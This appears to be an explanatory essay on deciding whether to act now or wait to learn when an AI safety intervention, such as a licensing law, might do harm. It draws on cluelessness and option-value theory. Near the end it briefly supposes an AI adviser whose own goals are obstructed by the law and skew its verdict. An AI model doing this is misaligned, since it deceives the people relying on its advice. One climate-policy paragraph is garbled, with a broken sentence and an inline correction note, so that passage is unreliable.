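# Acting now or waiting to learn when an AI safety intervention might do harm

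## What it means not to know whether an intervention helps or harms

AI safety is the attempt to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, either because the systems pursue goals their makers never intended or because people use them to hurt others or seize power. An intervention is any deliberate effort to prevent such harm, such as a law, a grant, a research programme or a campaign. Some interventions may make matters worse, and experienced people in the field disagree about which ones. Someone considering an intervention can therefore have to decide both whether to go ahead with it and whether to make that choice now or later, when the evidence may be better.

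A legislator might have a bill that would require companies to get a government licence before training an AI model above a certain size. She can bring it to a vote this year or in three years. The licences would leave a few closely supervised projects, which seem less likely than many unsupervised ones to produce a system that nobody can control. But they would also leave a very powerful technology with a few firms and the officials who oversee them, any of whom might abuse it. Rob Wiblin described the same dilemma while interviewing Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025. He said that guarding against uncontrolled AI usually means fewer projects and more restrictions, while guarding against a human power grab means spreading AI as widely as possible. He thought both worries were legitimate and did not know the solution.

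An intervention's sign is positive if its total effect is good and negative if its total effect is bad. Sign uncertainty is serious doubt, like the legislator's, about which it is.

Being unsure how much an intervention helps is a milder problem than being unsure whether it helps or harms. For example, in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, pays between $757 and $3,197 for each outcome as good as saving a child under five. The top of that range is about four times the bottom, but a donor who trusts the range and counts only those benefits already knows that her money helps, and better figures would only tell her how much.

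Ordinary risk also differs from sign uncertainty. A surgeon may know from thousands of earlier cases that an operation kills 2% of patients and cures most of the rest. She can't say how the next patient will fare, but she knows the operation does more good than harm overall, which is what we don't know about an intervention under sign uncertainty. Moral disagreement is different too, because it can persist when people agree on all the facts. Two legislators might predict the same consequences from the licensing bill and still vote differently because one cares more about preventing suffering and the other about preserving liberty, a disagreement that no study of licensing will settle. In practice, a person can have both kinds of doubt at once, unsure both what a law would do and how much the various results matter.

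Whether an intervention helps or harms also depends on what it is compared with. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves defines one act as better than another if its consequences are better, so the definition doesn't apply to an act taken alone. Suppose the licensing bill would do 10 units of good compared with passing no law, and a lighter bill, requiring only that companies publish their safety tests, would do 15. Then the licensing bill is worth +10 if the alternative is no law and −5 if passing it uses up the legislature's one chance to pass the lighter bill. Two people can disagree about whether the bill is "net negative" because each has a different alternative in mind. Comparing acts also makes the problem somewhat easier, because, as Greaves points out, choosing between two acts requires an estimate only of the difference between their consequences, not of everything that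 would follow from each.

Confidence that an intervention helps can also depend on how far ahead someone looks. Wiblin was fairly confident that some AI safety work would look more helpful than harmful in 20 or 50 years, but much less confident about its effects over a billion years.

### Two disputed interventions

Early public warnings about AI show how one act can both help and harm. A warning that machines may one day outthink and overpower people can lead researchers and governments to start on the problem before such machines exist. It can also convince ambitious founders and investors that an enormously powerful technology is within reach, and so may have drawn some of them, and their money, into building it. More money speeds up progress and leaves less time to prepare. Both effects depend on persuading people that AI will be powerful, since its power is the reason it could be dangerous.

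Climate policy has a close parallel. *What consequences?*, an essay from 2017, takes up *What consequences?*|

*(Correction: the unfinished paragraph just above contains a faulty marker and should be deleted. The text continues from here.)*

Climate policy has a close parallel in stratospheric aerosol injection, a cheap way to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The 2017 essay *What consequences?* considers what might happen if the idea were publicized. Publicity might lead to international agreements on its use, or it might alert a government that had never heard of the idea and would then try it alone. Secrecy is not clearly safer, because secrets leak, and leaked knowledge may do more damage than open knowledge.

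Founding a safety-minded AI company is the other example. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and the large funder Open Philanthropy, now works at one such company, Anthropic. He told 80,000 Hours that a company like this can develop safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to copy. Critics answer that one more strong competitor makes everyone race harder. Karnofsky disagrees because he thinks many of the other players don't want to slow down and would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal. He has a large financial stake in the question, since his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic. But he grants that progress would slow slightly if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, and that slower progress would be better, all else equal. He thinks the loss of safety work would matter more.

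So the two sides agree on the direction of each effect but disagree about its size. If the benefit and the harm are each between 5 and 20 units, the total could be anywhere from −15 to +15, so uncertainty about the size of the two effects makes the sign of the total uncertain too.

### Cluelessness, simple and complex

Cluelessness means having no adequate grounds for judging which of two options has the better overall consequences. Greaves and Mogensen both start from an argument that James Lenman published in 2000. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) breaks the argument into steps. Many acts affect which people come to exist. Those people act in turn, and so do their descendants, so anyone can foresee only a tiny part of the total consequences. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether we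 are acting rightly. Lenman meant this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that consequences alone make acts right or wrong, but the problem also troubles anybody who gives consequences some weight.

Greaves rejects two assumptions that would avoid this problem: that effects fade with time, and that unforeseen effects cancel out. Effects don't fade with time. For example, helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which child a couple conceives that day, and everything that child later does. We also can't expect unforeseen effects to cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit, independently of the others, the expected distance of the total from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects, from about 8 units after 100 effects to about 80 after 10,000.

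Greaves answers by comparing expected values, the averages of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible one in which the dictator arises because nobody helped her. Because the two stories are equally probable, they cancel out in the comparison. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

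The reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. In its unrestricted form, the principle contradicts itself. If all you know is that someone will take a book from a shelf, the chance that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but smaller if you list several colours separately. Greaves replies that some restricted version must still be sound, since medical statistics depends on something like it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction she builds on this principle fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

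Complex cluelessness arises in a choice between two acts when there are reasons to expect one to have systematically better unforeseen consequences, reasons to expect the same of the other, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves again uses the example of bednets. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, though researchers find the net effect hard to estimate, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetric, so the principle of indifference doesn't justify treating them as cancelling out.

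The disputed AI interventions seem to involve the complex kind of uncertainty. A licensing law might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also put AI under the control of a few people, and these conflicting possibilities are a reason to hesitate over it. The law would also change who meets whom, and so who is born, but that is no reason to hesitate.

Mogensen argues that the evidence may be too thin to support any single probability, and that a set of probabilities better represents this state of mind. Suppose the licensing bill does 100 units of good if it works and 100 units of harm if it backfires. If every probability of success from 45% to 60% seems reasonable, the expected value runs from −10 to +20. Mogensen examines a rule called maximality, under which a person should prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the set. Neither voting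 for the bill nor voting against it passes that test, so the rule permits both and gives no special weight to leaving things alone.

Greaves allows that a more deflationary view may be correct, on which a rational person simply settles on some probability, say 52%, and acts on it. The bill then has an expected value of +4 and narrowly wins. Whether this view is correct matters a good deal, because it implies that one option is still better even when the decision is close and uncomfortable.

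### What people in the field say about their own odds

Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether someone doing well-defined AI safety work could be 60% confident of a positive effect and 40% of a "neutral or harmful" one, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky thought they were worse than 51 to 49 for people trying to improve the very long-run future. He said that the more considerations one learns about, the closer the figure gets to "50+ε%", just above 50%. He said 60 to 40 was more reasonable for people with narrower aims.

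Karnofsky's example was alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A promising technique might draw people away from another approach that would have worked, lead a company to believe the problem was solved when it wasn't, or give a malicious group firmer control over its AI. He also mentioned a more ordinary possibility, that a safety researcher annoys the wrong person at the wrong time.

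A popular paraphrase of Karnofsky's remark is more precise than what he said. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Brinkman et al., 2026) opens by saying that Karnofsky sees a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse, though a footnote labels this a paraphrase and quotes him at length. The 49% in Wiblin's question included the chance that the work makes no difference, which Wiblin thought by far the most likely result. Counting "no effect" as harm lowers the expected value. With equal stakes of 100 units, a 51% chance of good and a 49% chance of harm give an expected value of +2, but if 30 of those 49 points belong to "no effect", it is +32. Karnofsky did say later in the interview that most things touching AI policy have a chance of being negative "approaching 50%", but he didn't put the chance of harm at 49% for his own work.

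Karnofsky still favours working on AI, mainly because he thinks even slightly favourable odds are worth taking on what may be the most important event in human history. He thinks AI is probably the best cause to work in, but not by orders of magnitude, because doubt about whether the work helps or harms partly offsets the higher stakes. He also expects the efforts of many people to be more reliable than the efforts of one, provided their mistakes are not all the same. For example, if 1,001 independent projects of equal weight each have a 51% chance of helping and otherwise do equal harm, the chance that most of them help is about 74%, and with 10,001 projects it is about 98%. But independence is a strong assumption for a field whose members read the same papers and share many of the same theories. Averaging across projects also doesn't make a legislator's single bill any more likely to help.

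Jesse Clifton, then executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, drew a different conclusion. The Center works to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, Clifton (2025) wrote that he had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of interventions against s-risk, meaning whether they raise or lower expected suffering. He no longer thought it made sense for him to lead the organisation. He stayed on part-time and took up animal welfare grantmaking elsewhere, though he wasn't confident that this work avoided the same problem. The Center's other conceptual researchers had come to a similar view, but its board and remaining staff had not, and its work continued under new leaders.

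Karnofsky thinks his work could easily turn out badly but still judges it a good bet, whereas Clifton could no longer tell whether the bet was good.

### Three things people call waiting

The legislator could respond by delaying the vote for three years, but "waiting" might mean using that time in very different ways.

She might do nothing with the bill. She may still get evidence, because AI will develop, other countries may pass licensing laws, and the news will report some of the results. But it would be a matter of luck if that evidence addressed her particular doubt.

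She might instead study the question by listing the ways the bill could backfire, paying people to find out how likely each one is, and deciding beforehand which findings would change her vote. If she worries that licences would drive out small companies, she can look at how licensing affected small companies in other industries. This is the clearest case of waiting to learn, which means putting off a decision until there is better evidence. It can still fail, particularly if neither she nor her researchers have thought of the real danger.

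Or she might prepare to act, by recruiting inspectors and drafting the technical rules so that the law could take effect soon after a vote. She could spend the three years this way without learning anything about whether the law would help or harm.

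## When waiting is worth more than acting

Doubt about whether an intervention helps or harms is a reason to wait only if something learned during the wait could change the decision. If the legislator would vote for the licensing bill whatever her researchers found, three years of study would only delay the law. But suppose she would oppose the bill if they found, for example, that licences drove most small companies out of every industry that adopted them. The study might then keep her from passing a harmful law, and she has to decide whether that chance is worth the delay.

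### Why free evidence never hurts

The mathematician I. J. Good proved the simplest version of this result in 1967, for cases where gathering the evidence has no downside. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about betting on a horse named Eclipse. A bettor can work out Eclipse's chance of winning from the single fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from everything she knows about the race. Anyone would rather bet using the second figure. But the theory Ayer was discussing treats a probability as a logical relation between a claim and some evidence. Both figures are correct under that theory, so it doesn't explain why the second is a better guide.

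Good's answer was that a person who looks at free evidence before choosing can expect to do at least as well as one who doesn't look. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Someone who chooses now has to pick one act and live with it, whatever the evidence would have shown. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each possible result. She could still pick the same act every time, so looking can't lower her expected value. It raises her expected value only if some result would make her prefer a different act. In symbols, with each average weighted by the probabilities of the results:

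average of (the best act's value after each result) ≥ best of (each act's average value over all results)

Before Good, Frank Ramsey proved a similar theorem in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

The theorem requires that the person choose whatever has the highest expected value, both before and after she learns, and that she revise her beliefs by the standard rule. Under that rule, her new probability for a hypothesis is the one she previously gave it supposing the evidence was true. Good assumed that she learns the evidence for certain, but Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that leaves her unsure. She also needs a single probability for each hypothesis. The theorem can fail for someone who has a set of probabilities instead, and Mogensen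 thinks we sometimes should have a set.

The most important condition here is that the evidence is free. Good pointed out that his argument covers evidence a person already has, since consulting it is a kind of observation and usually takes almost no time or effort. So the legislator should read the reports on her desk before she votes. But waiting three years for new ones is not free, because the catastrophe that the bill might have prevented could happen in the meantime.

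### A model with a price on delay

Torsell quotes an example from Hosiasson's paper that contains most of what is needed to model the legislator's choice. A photographer has to decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, where he can take his pictures only if the weather is fine. His decision should depend on the probability of fine weather, how much he would gain from the trip if it were fine, and how much he would lose if it rained.

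For the licensing bill, let p be the probability that the law would be good, G the gain if it is good and L the loss if it is bad. Never passing it counts as zero. Passing it now is then worth

pG − (1−p)L.

Waiting brings in two more numbers. The first is the signal accuracy, q, which is the probability that what she learns points to the truth, whether the law is in fact good or bad. A coin toss has a q of 0.5 and a perfect study has a q of 1. The second is the retained share, k, which is the expected share of the law's effect, good or bad, that she can still get after the wait. If there is a 50% chance that nobody will be able to pass the bill in three years' time, and passing it then would otherwise do just as much, k is 0.5. Waiting, and then passing the bill only if the signal is favourable, is worth

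k[pqG − (1−p)(1−q)L].

The first term in the brackets covers good laws that the study correctly supports, and the second covers bad laws that it wrongly supports. When the signal is unfavourable, she drops the bill and gets zero.

Suppose G and L are both 100 units, p is 0.55 and q is 0.7. Of 1,000 bills like this one, 550 are good and 450 are bad. A legislator who passes them all gains 100 units on each good bill and loses 100 on each bad one, for an average gain of 10 per bill. If she waits for a study of each, the studies support 385 of the good bills and 135 of the bad ones. She passes those 520 and drops the rest, for an average gain of 25 per bill over the whole 1,000. The improvement of 15 comes entirely from the 480 bills she drops, since 315 of them are bad and only 165 are good.

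That is the result if delay doesn't reduce the law's expected effect. If it does, waiting is worth 25k, where k is the expected share of the effect that remains, and waiting is better than acting now whenever k is above 0.4. So the legislator could expect to lose more than half of the law's effect to delay and still do better by waiting.

The threshold is so low because delaying gives up little expected value. At odds of 55 to 45, the expected gain and the expected loss from acting now nearly cancel.

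Now suppose she is much more confident, with p at 0.8, and the study is better too, with q at 0.9. Acting now is worth 60 and waiting is worth 70k, so she should wait only if k is above about 0.86. Even an excellent study isn't worth much delay to her, because she will probably end up doing what she would have done without it.

A weaker study can be worth no delay. If p stays at 0.8 and q is 0.7, then out of 1,000 bills, 240 good ones and 140 bad ones would get unfavourable studies. Most of the bills with an unfavourable study are still good, so she should pass those too, and the study can't change her vote. When G and L are equal and p is above one half, an unfavourable signal should stop her only if q is greater than p. If p and q are both 0.55, equal numbers of good and bad bills get unfavourable studies. She gains nothing by dropping them, so waiting is worth 10k, and she may as well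 vote today.

With equal stakes, the two formulas simplify, and waiting is better when k is greater than (2p−1)/(p+q−1). The table gives this break-even k for several combinations of p and q. A dash means the signal can't usefully change the decision, so no delay is worthwhile.

| Probability the law is good (p) | q = 0.6 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
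| 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 0.60 | – | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | – | – | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | – | – | – | 0.86 |

In the top row, someone who believes that an intervention has a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing equal harm should give up four-fifths of its effect for a signal that is right only 60% of the time. When the odds are this close to even, delay loses little expected value, provided that learning is possible. If it isn't, and q stays at 0.5, the same person with the same doubt expects 2 units from acting now and 2k from acting later, so waiting only loses value.

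Waiting also makes sense for someone who leans slightly against the bill. If p is 0.45, passing it now is worth −10, so she would vote it down if she had to decide today. But waiting for a signal with a q of 0.7 is worth 15k, which is more than zero however small k is. She should try to keep the bill alive if she can do so without giving anything up.

The value of waiting depends on the stakes as well as on p. Suppose p is 0.8, but a bad law would do 300 units of harm, against 100 units of good from a good one. Acting now is worth only 20. A study with a q of 0.7 was useless to the equally confident legislator with equal stakes, but it could change the vote here, because after an unfavourable result the expected loss is larger than the expected gain. Waiting is worth 38k, so she should wait if k is above 0.53. Delay loses little when the expected value of acting now is close to zero compared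 with the size of the stakes, which can happen with a small chance of a very large harm as well as with even odds.

### When the action can be undone

So far we have assumed that the law is permanent. If the legislature can repeal it, the legislator can instead pass the bill now, continue the study, and repeal the law if the results are bad.

Let u be the reversible share, the part of the law's effect that repeal can undo, and assume for now that it is the same for gains and losses. In the example with p at 0.55 and q at 0.7, repealing the law on an unfavourable signal avoids up to 31.5 units of expected harm and gives up as much as 16.5 units of expected good. This adds up to 15 units to the value of acting now, which becomes 10 + 15u, or 22 if u is 0.8. Waiting is still worth 25k, so it is better than acting now only if k is above 0.88, compared with 0.4 before. If repeal could undo everything,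 acting now would be worth 25 and waiting could never do better.

This calculation assumes that the legislature really would repeal the law. It also assumes that the study would be as accurate after the law passes as before. That might be too pessimistic, since a law in force produces evidence of its own.

The assumption that good and bad effects are equally reversible is more doubtful. Repealing the licensing law would end the supervision of AI projects at once, but the licensed companies would keep the money, staff and political connections they had acquired while they had the market to themselves. Suppose repeal would undo 80% of the good but only 20% of the harm. Passing the law now and repealing it on a bad signal would then be worth about 3, less than the 10 she would get by passing it and leaving it in place. So before she relies on repeal, she needs to know which of the law's effects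 it would undo.

### Two measures of the value of an open choice

Economists worked out much of this theory for land and factories. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, in the same year, studied irreversible choices. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) presents the simplest version, in which an official must decide whether to develop a piece of land now or preserve it for the time being. Developing it destroys the natural landscape for good, while preserving it lets him learn how valuable the land is developed or preserved and then decide again.

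An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the average benefit of developing the land with the average benefit of preserving it. It therefore leaves out the advantage of being able to use what the official learns if he preserves the land now. Arrow and Fisher called this advantage quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

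By the test in Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013), you should act now only if the net value of acting now is greater than the sum of quasi-option value and what he calls simple option value. Quasi-option value is the value of postponing when you expect to learn, minus the value of postponing when you don't. Simple option value is what you gain by being able to act later without having learned anything, compared with never acting.

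The licensing example fits this test. If k is 0.8, waiting for the study is worth 20 and waiting without a study is worth 8, so the quasi-option value is 12 and the simple option value is 8. Their sum exceeds the 10 units she would get by voting now, so she should wait. If k is only 0.3, the quasi-option value is 4.5 and the simple option value is 3. Their sum is less than 10, so she should vote now even though the quasi-option value is still positive. Waiting nearly always has some option value for anyone who might learn something useful, so an argument for waiting has to show that this value is large enough to outweigh the value of acting now.

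Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for business investment, known as real options because it treats the chance to invest like a financial option to buy a share. Fisher describes their basic case as a firm that could build a factory making one widget a year forever. The factory costs $1,000, the interest rate is 10%, and a widget sells for $100 this year. From next year on, the price will be either $150 or $50, with equal probability. The expected income from building now is worth $1,100 today, so building seems to earn $100. But a firm that waits a year can build only if the price has gone up, when the factory will be worth $1,650 and earn $650. Since there is a 50% chance of this, waiting is worth half of $650, discounted by a year, or about $295. A firm that builds now because the expected value is greater than the cost, as the standard rule recommends, gives up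 almost $200.

Dixit and Pindyck measure the value of the option as the difference between the best the firm can do when it is free to wait and the best it can do when it must choose now or never, which is $195 for the factory. Fisher argued that this measure and quasi-option value are formally equivalent, but Traeger shows that they can differ. For the legislator with k at 0.8, waiting is worth 20 and her best now-or-never choice is worth 10, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 10, while the quasi-option value is 12. With k at 0.3, the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero and the quasi-option value is 4.5. In this example the two are equal only if delay loses nothing, when both are 15. Either measure leads to the right decision if she uses it correctly, but she should not treat a positive quasi-option value as sufficient reason to wait, as she could a positive Dixit–Pindyck value.

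Waiting also becomes less valuable as a deadline nears. Al-Aradi, Cartea and Jaimungal (2018), in *Technical Uncertainty in Real Options with Learning*, model an investor who has until a fixed date to invest in an oil field and whose estimates of its size become more accurate with time. The option to wait is worth most at the start, when the investor has the most time left to learn. As the deadline approaches, the decision comes to depend on whether the investment is likely to cover its costs. A legislator who was right to wait in her first year in office might therefore be wrong to wait in her last, even if she is just as unsure about the bill.

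### Irreversible actions and irreversible delays

Irreversibility was a reason for caution in Arrow and Fisher's example because only development was irreversible, and preserving the land kept both choices open. Climate policy is harder because delay has permanent effects too, so irreversibility doesn't always favor caution.

Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) describes two irreversibilities that work in opposite directions. A policy to reduce pollution makes companies spend money they can't recover on equipment, which is a reason to wait until it is clearer whether the policy is needed. But pollution can do lasting damage, which is a reason to adopt the policy early.

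He compares them in a model with two dates. The government can spend $2 billion now to end emissions of a pollutant, or it can decide in ten years, when it will know whether each ton in the environment does $10 or $30 of damage a year. The two damage levels are equally likely. About 2% of the pollutant disappears naturally each year. On a conventional calculation, the policy is worth adopting today, with an expected net benefit of $0.5 billion.

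Waiting is slightly better, by $0.087 billion. The government avoids spending the $2 billion now and has only a 50% chance of spending it later, which saves $1.330 billion in present value. The extra pollution costs $1.243 billion. Of this, $0.824 billion comes from emissions in the first ten years, and the rest comes from continued emissions if the damage proves to be low and the government never adopts the policy.

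Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. If only 1% of the pollutant disappears each year, the cost of the extra pollution rises to $1.492 billion, and acting now is better by $0.162 billion. If the possible damages are $0 and $40 instead of $10 and $30, which have the same average, waiting is better again, by $0.506 billion with the faster decay and $0.341 billion with the slower decay.

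Pindyck explains that waiting has value in his model because the government might learn that damage is low and avoid paying for a policy it doesn't need. If damage is high, the government will adopt the policy anyway. The same is true of the licensing bill, where the whole benefit of the study came from the bills that the legislator dropped. A frightening possibility that would lead her to pass the bill now or later adds nothing to what she could gain by waiting, though it may greatly increase the harm from delay.

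Later work has not settled which irreversibility matters more for the climate. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, which favors acting early, but most of the money spent on reducing emissions can't be recovered, which favors waiting. In *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change* (2020), Pindyck says that the net effect is ambiguous. He cites several theoretical studies of the problem but says that they don't show which policy governments should adopt. He also doubts that waiting would resolve the uncertainty soon. Between the 2007 and 2014 reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the uncertainty about how strongly carbon dioxide affects temperature increased.

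*Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) comes closer to the problem of an unknown sign. In its model, the damage done by each unit of pollution is on average either rising or falling, at the same rate in both cases, and the government doesn't know which. It watches the actual damage, which also fluctuates at random, and gradually becomes more confident about the trend. The best policy is to act once its confidence that damage is rising passes a threshold. The threshold increases over time, so a government that has watched for longer should demand more certainty before it acts.

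Two kinds of uncertainty have opposite effects in their calculations. The government waits longer on average when random fluctuations are larger, because the trend is harder to see, but acts sooner when the two possible trends are further apart, because the evidence reveals more quickly which one is real. These averages cover only the cases in which it eventually acts, and they come from numerical illustrations, so they aren't estimates of how long a real government should wait. But they show why "the more uncertain we are, the longer we should wait" is a bad rule. A legislator who thinks licensing will be either very good or very bad might learn which it is sooner than one who expects a modest effect, provided the effects appear before it is too late to respond.

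With AI, both acting and waiting can be irreversible. A company might publish a powerful model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that independent researchers can look for dangerous flaws. If criminals turn out to benefit more than the researchers do, the company can't recall the copies. Putting off a rule that would make companies protect their weights against theft can also be irreversible. If somebody steals a model during the wait, a later rule can protect the next model but can't get that one back. The legislator can't avoid irreversibility in such cases by doing less, so she has to ask how likely each permanent mistake is and how bad it would be.

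### What the model leaves out

The model applies the same retained share to gains and losses, but delay may affect them differently. Suppose that in three years the licensing bill would keep 40% of its power to do good, because dangerous systems would already exist, and 80% of its power to do harm. Waiting for the study in the main example would then be worth about 4.6, and acting now would be better. If the percentages were reversed, waiting would be worth about 25, as much as if the bill had kept its full effect. An overall estimate that "about 60%" of the effect would survive could describe either case.

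Another simplification is that the legislator knows how accurate her study will be. Suppose she believes that q is 0.7 when it is really 0.55. With k at 0.8, she expects waiting to be worth 20 but gets only 8, which is 2 less than if she had acted at once. That loss is small compared with the 10 she would have gained by waiting if she had been right about the study. With k at 0.5, she would lose 5 by waiting if the study were useless and gain only 2.5 if it were as good as she hoped. She therefore needs to be more confident that she will learn something when a delay would lose more value.

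The study is also free in the model, apart from the delay. She would subtract any cost of the study from the value of waiting. With k at 0.8, she could spend the equivalent of up to 10 units on research before voting now became the better choice.

The model also gives equal weight to a gain of 100 and a loss of 100, but someone who especially wants to avoid catastrophe might not. In climate policy, this preference favours early action. Pindyck compares cutting emissions to buying insurance against an unlikely disaster, though he adds that nobody can calculate the insurance's exact value because of the same uncertainty that makes it valuable. The comparison is harder to apply to the licensing bill, because passing it and rejecting it could each lead to a catastrophe. Even if the legislator most wants to avoid catastrophe, she needs some idea which one is more likely before that preference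 can help her decide how to vote.

Finally, nothing happens during the model's three years except that the law loses some of its effect and the legislator gets her signal. In reality, the delay itself may have good or bad effects, whether or not she ever passes the bill. Companies will also keep building AI, and other legislators may pass a different law before she decides.

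## Whether the sign can be learned in time

Waiting was worthwhile for the legislator only because her study's signal accuracy, q, was well above 0.5. If q is 0.5, she gives up part of the law's effect by waiting and learns nothing. A study could probably measure what licences do to small companies within three years. But she wants to know whether the law does more good than harm in total, including effects that may take decades to appear and effects that nobody has thought of, and it is much less clear how she could find that out.

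Asking experts has not settled questions like hers. In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, Luke Muehlhauser (2023), then at Open Philanthropy, recommended several policies, including a licence for developing the most advanced models. He warned that "many experts oppose (or support) each one" and that further analysis might show any of them to be harmful overall. A year earlier, he had weakly favoured a different group of policies, which included subsidies for making computer chips in the United States. He now weakly expected those to do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner, but he added that more analysis could change his mind back.

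In late 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities invited 229 people with knowledge of AI governance to take a survey and received 107 responses. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) explains that the survey asked respondents how they would feel about money going to each of 53 possible goals. MichaelA and MaxRa put the results in a separate folder with a policy on sharing them, and their public post gives no figure for how many people thought a goal harmful. The answers also became outdated quickly. A member of the team later commented that the survey came before ChatGPT and other events that had greatly changed the work to be done.

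Experts agree much more when the question is narrower. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts in 2023 what AI companies should do. They found overwhelming support for many practices, such as assessing a model's risks before release and letting outsiders audit it. But someone can support audits without any idea of how they will affect the next thousand years.

Muehlhauser's change of mind shows that a year of analysis can reverse a careful person's verdict, but not that the new verdict is more accurate, which is what q measures.

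### From near-term results to total effects

Suppose the legislator's study identifies the sign of the law's effects over three years with 95% accuracy, and that for 60% of laws like hers, the three-year effects have the same sign as the total effects. If the two kinds of error are independent, there is a 57% chance that the study is right about the three years and they match the total. There is also a 2% chance that it is wrong about the three years and they don't match the total, in which case its result still gives the correct sign for the total effects. So q is only 0.59.

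With p at 0.55 and equal stakes, she should then wait only if the law keeps more than 71% of its effect. A perfect study of the three years would raise q only to 0.6 and lower the break-even share to 67%. But if near-term and total effects matched 80% of the time, the original study would have a q of 0.77, and she should wait if the law kept more than 31% of its effect. She would therefore gain more from learning how early effects relate to later ones than from measuring the early effects more precisely.

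Nobody has seen the total effects of any law, so nobody can calculate how often early effects match total effects. Historians could compare a policy's effects over its first three years with its effects over fifty, but the comparison would leave out later effects and might not apply to a world with much more powerful AI.

Gregory Lewis argues that this is too pessimistic. People can forecast difficult political events better than chance, even when they know little about the countries involved, and judging which acts are better in the long run seems to need similar guesswork. Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*, replies that nobody has direct evidence that intuitions about total consequences are reliable. He grants that forecasting research is weak evidence for them, but he thinks there is no clear way to weigh it against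 the reasons to distrust them, such as biases in which possibilities people think of.

Election forecasters find out within months whether they were right and can change their methods, but forecasters don't get that feedback when they predict a law's effect on the distant future. Success at predicting elections is therefore some reason to believe that q is above 0.5 for the legislator's question, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether q is 0.51 or 0.7.

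### Better theory and better advisers

A good theory could replace some of the missing observations. Engineers can predict that a new bridge will last a century because they understand what makes bridges fail. If researchers understood equally well how laws shape powerful technologies, the legislator could predict some of the law's later effects.

A critic asked DiGiovanni whether a theory of society about as good as twentieth-century economics would let people judge projects such as founding an AI safety movement. He said it wouldn't, because a movement that succeeds in improving the far future is too unlike the cases such a theory would cover. In an August 2026 Q&A, a reader asked whether a theory of movements that try to shape transformative technologies, which would at least cover the right cases, would be enough and, if not, why not. Researchers might not have developed the theory yet,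 it might be impossible to test because nobody can observe these movements' effects on the far future, or the most important considerations might lie beyond any theory people could think of.

The value of waiting depends heavily on the answer. If researchers just haven't done the work, paying them to do it could raise q. If the theory is untestable or misses what matters most, q may stay close to 0.5 however long the legislator waits.

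To make progress, DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where people have discovered crucial considerations (ones that can overturn an earlier verdict) at different rates. A method that stayed accurate in fields where such discoveries were frequent would deserve more trust when applied to AI.

More capable AI systems might also advise the legislator. They could read everything people have written about licensing, model the bill's effects in detail and look for ways it could backfire, and they might find problems that no human had noticed. But she would need a reason to trust their overall verdict. She could check their record on questions with known answers, but she would learn little from it about their accuracy on effects a thousand years away. And an AI system might have goals that a licensing law would obstruct, so a good record on other subjects might not carry over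 to this one.

An AI's argument can still be useful when people can check each step. A 2026 essay by an AI model on this subject makes such an argument, which appears below, and readers can confirm its main result with a few lines of algebra. An unsupported assurance that the law is good in the long run would be much harder to use.

### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

In a series of essays in 2025, DiGiovanni argued that unawareness, as well as the lack of feedback, is an obstacle to learning the sign of an intervention. Unawareness means not having conceived of some relevant possibilities, or having conceived of them only coarsely. The legislator may never have thought of the way her law will fail, and the possibilities she has thought of are vague. For example, "a few firms control AI" could describe a well-regulated industry or a dictatorship.

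The June 2026 summary divides the argument into three premises.

An impartial altruist gives equal weight to everyone's interests, wherever and whenever they live. Under the normative premise, she is justified in preferring one act to another because of its consequences only if she has grounds to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could take every possible consequence into account, would give that act the higher expected value. A rule of thumb such as "prevent obvious disasters" isn't enough unless she also has reason to believe that acts which follow it have better total consequences.

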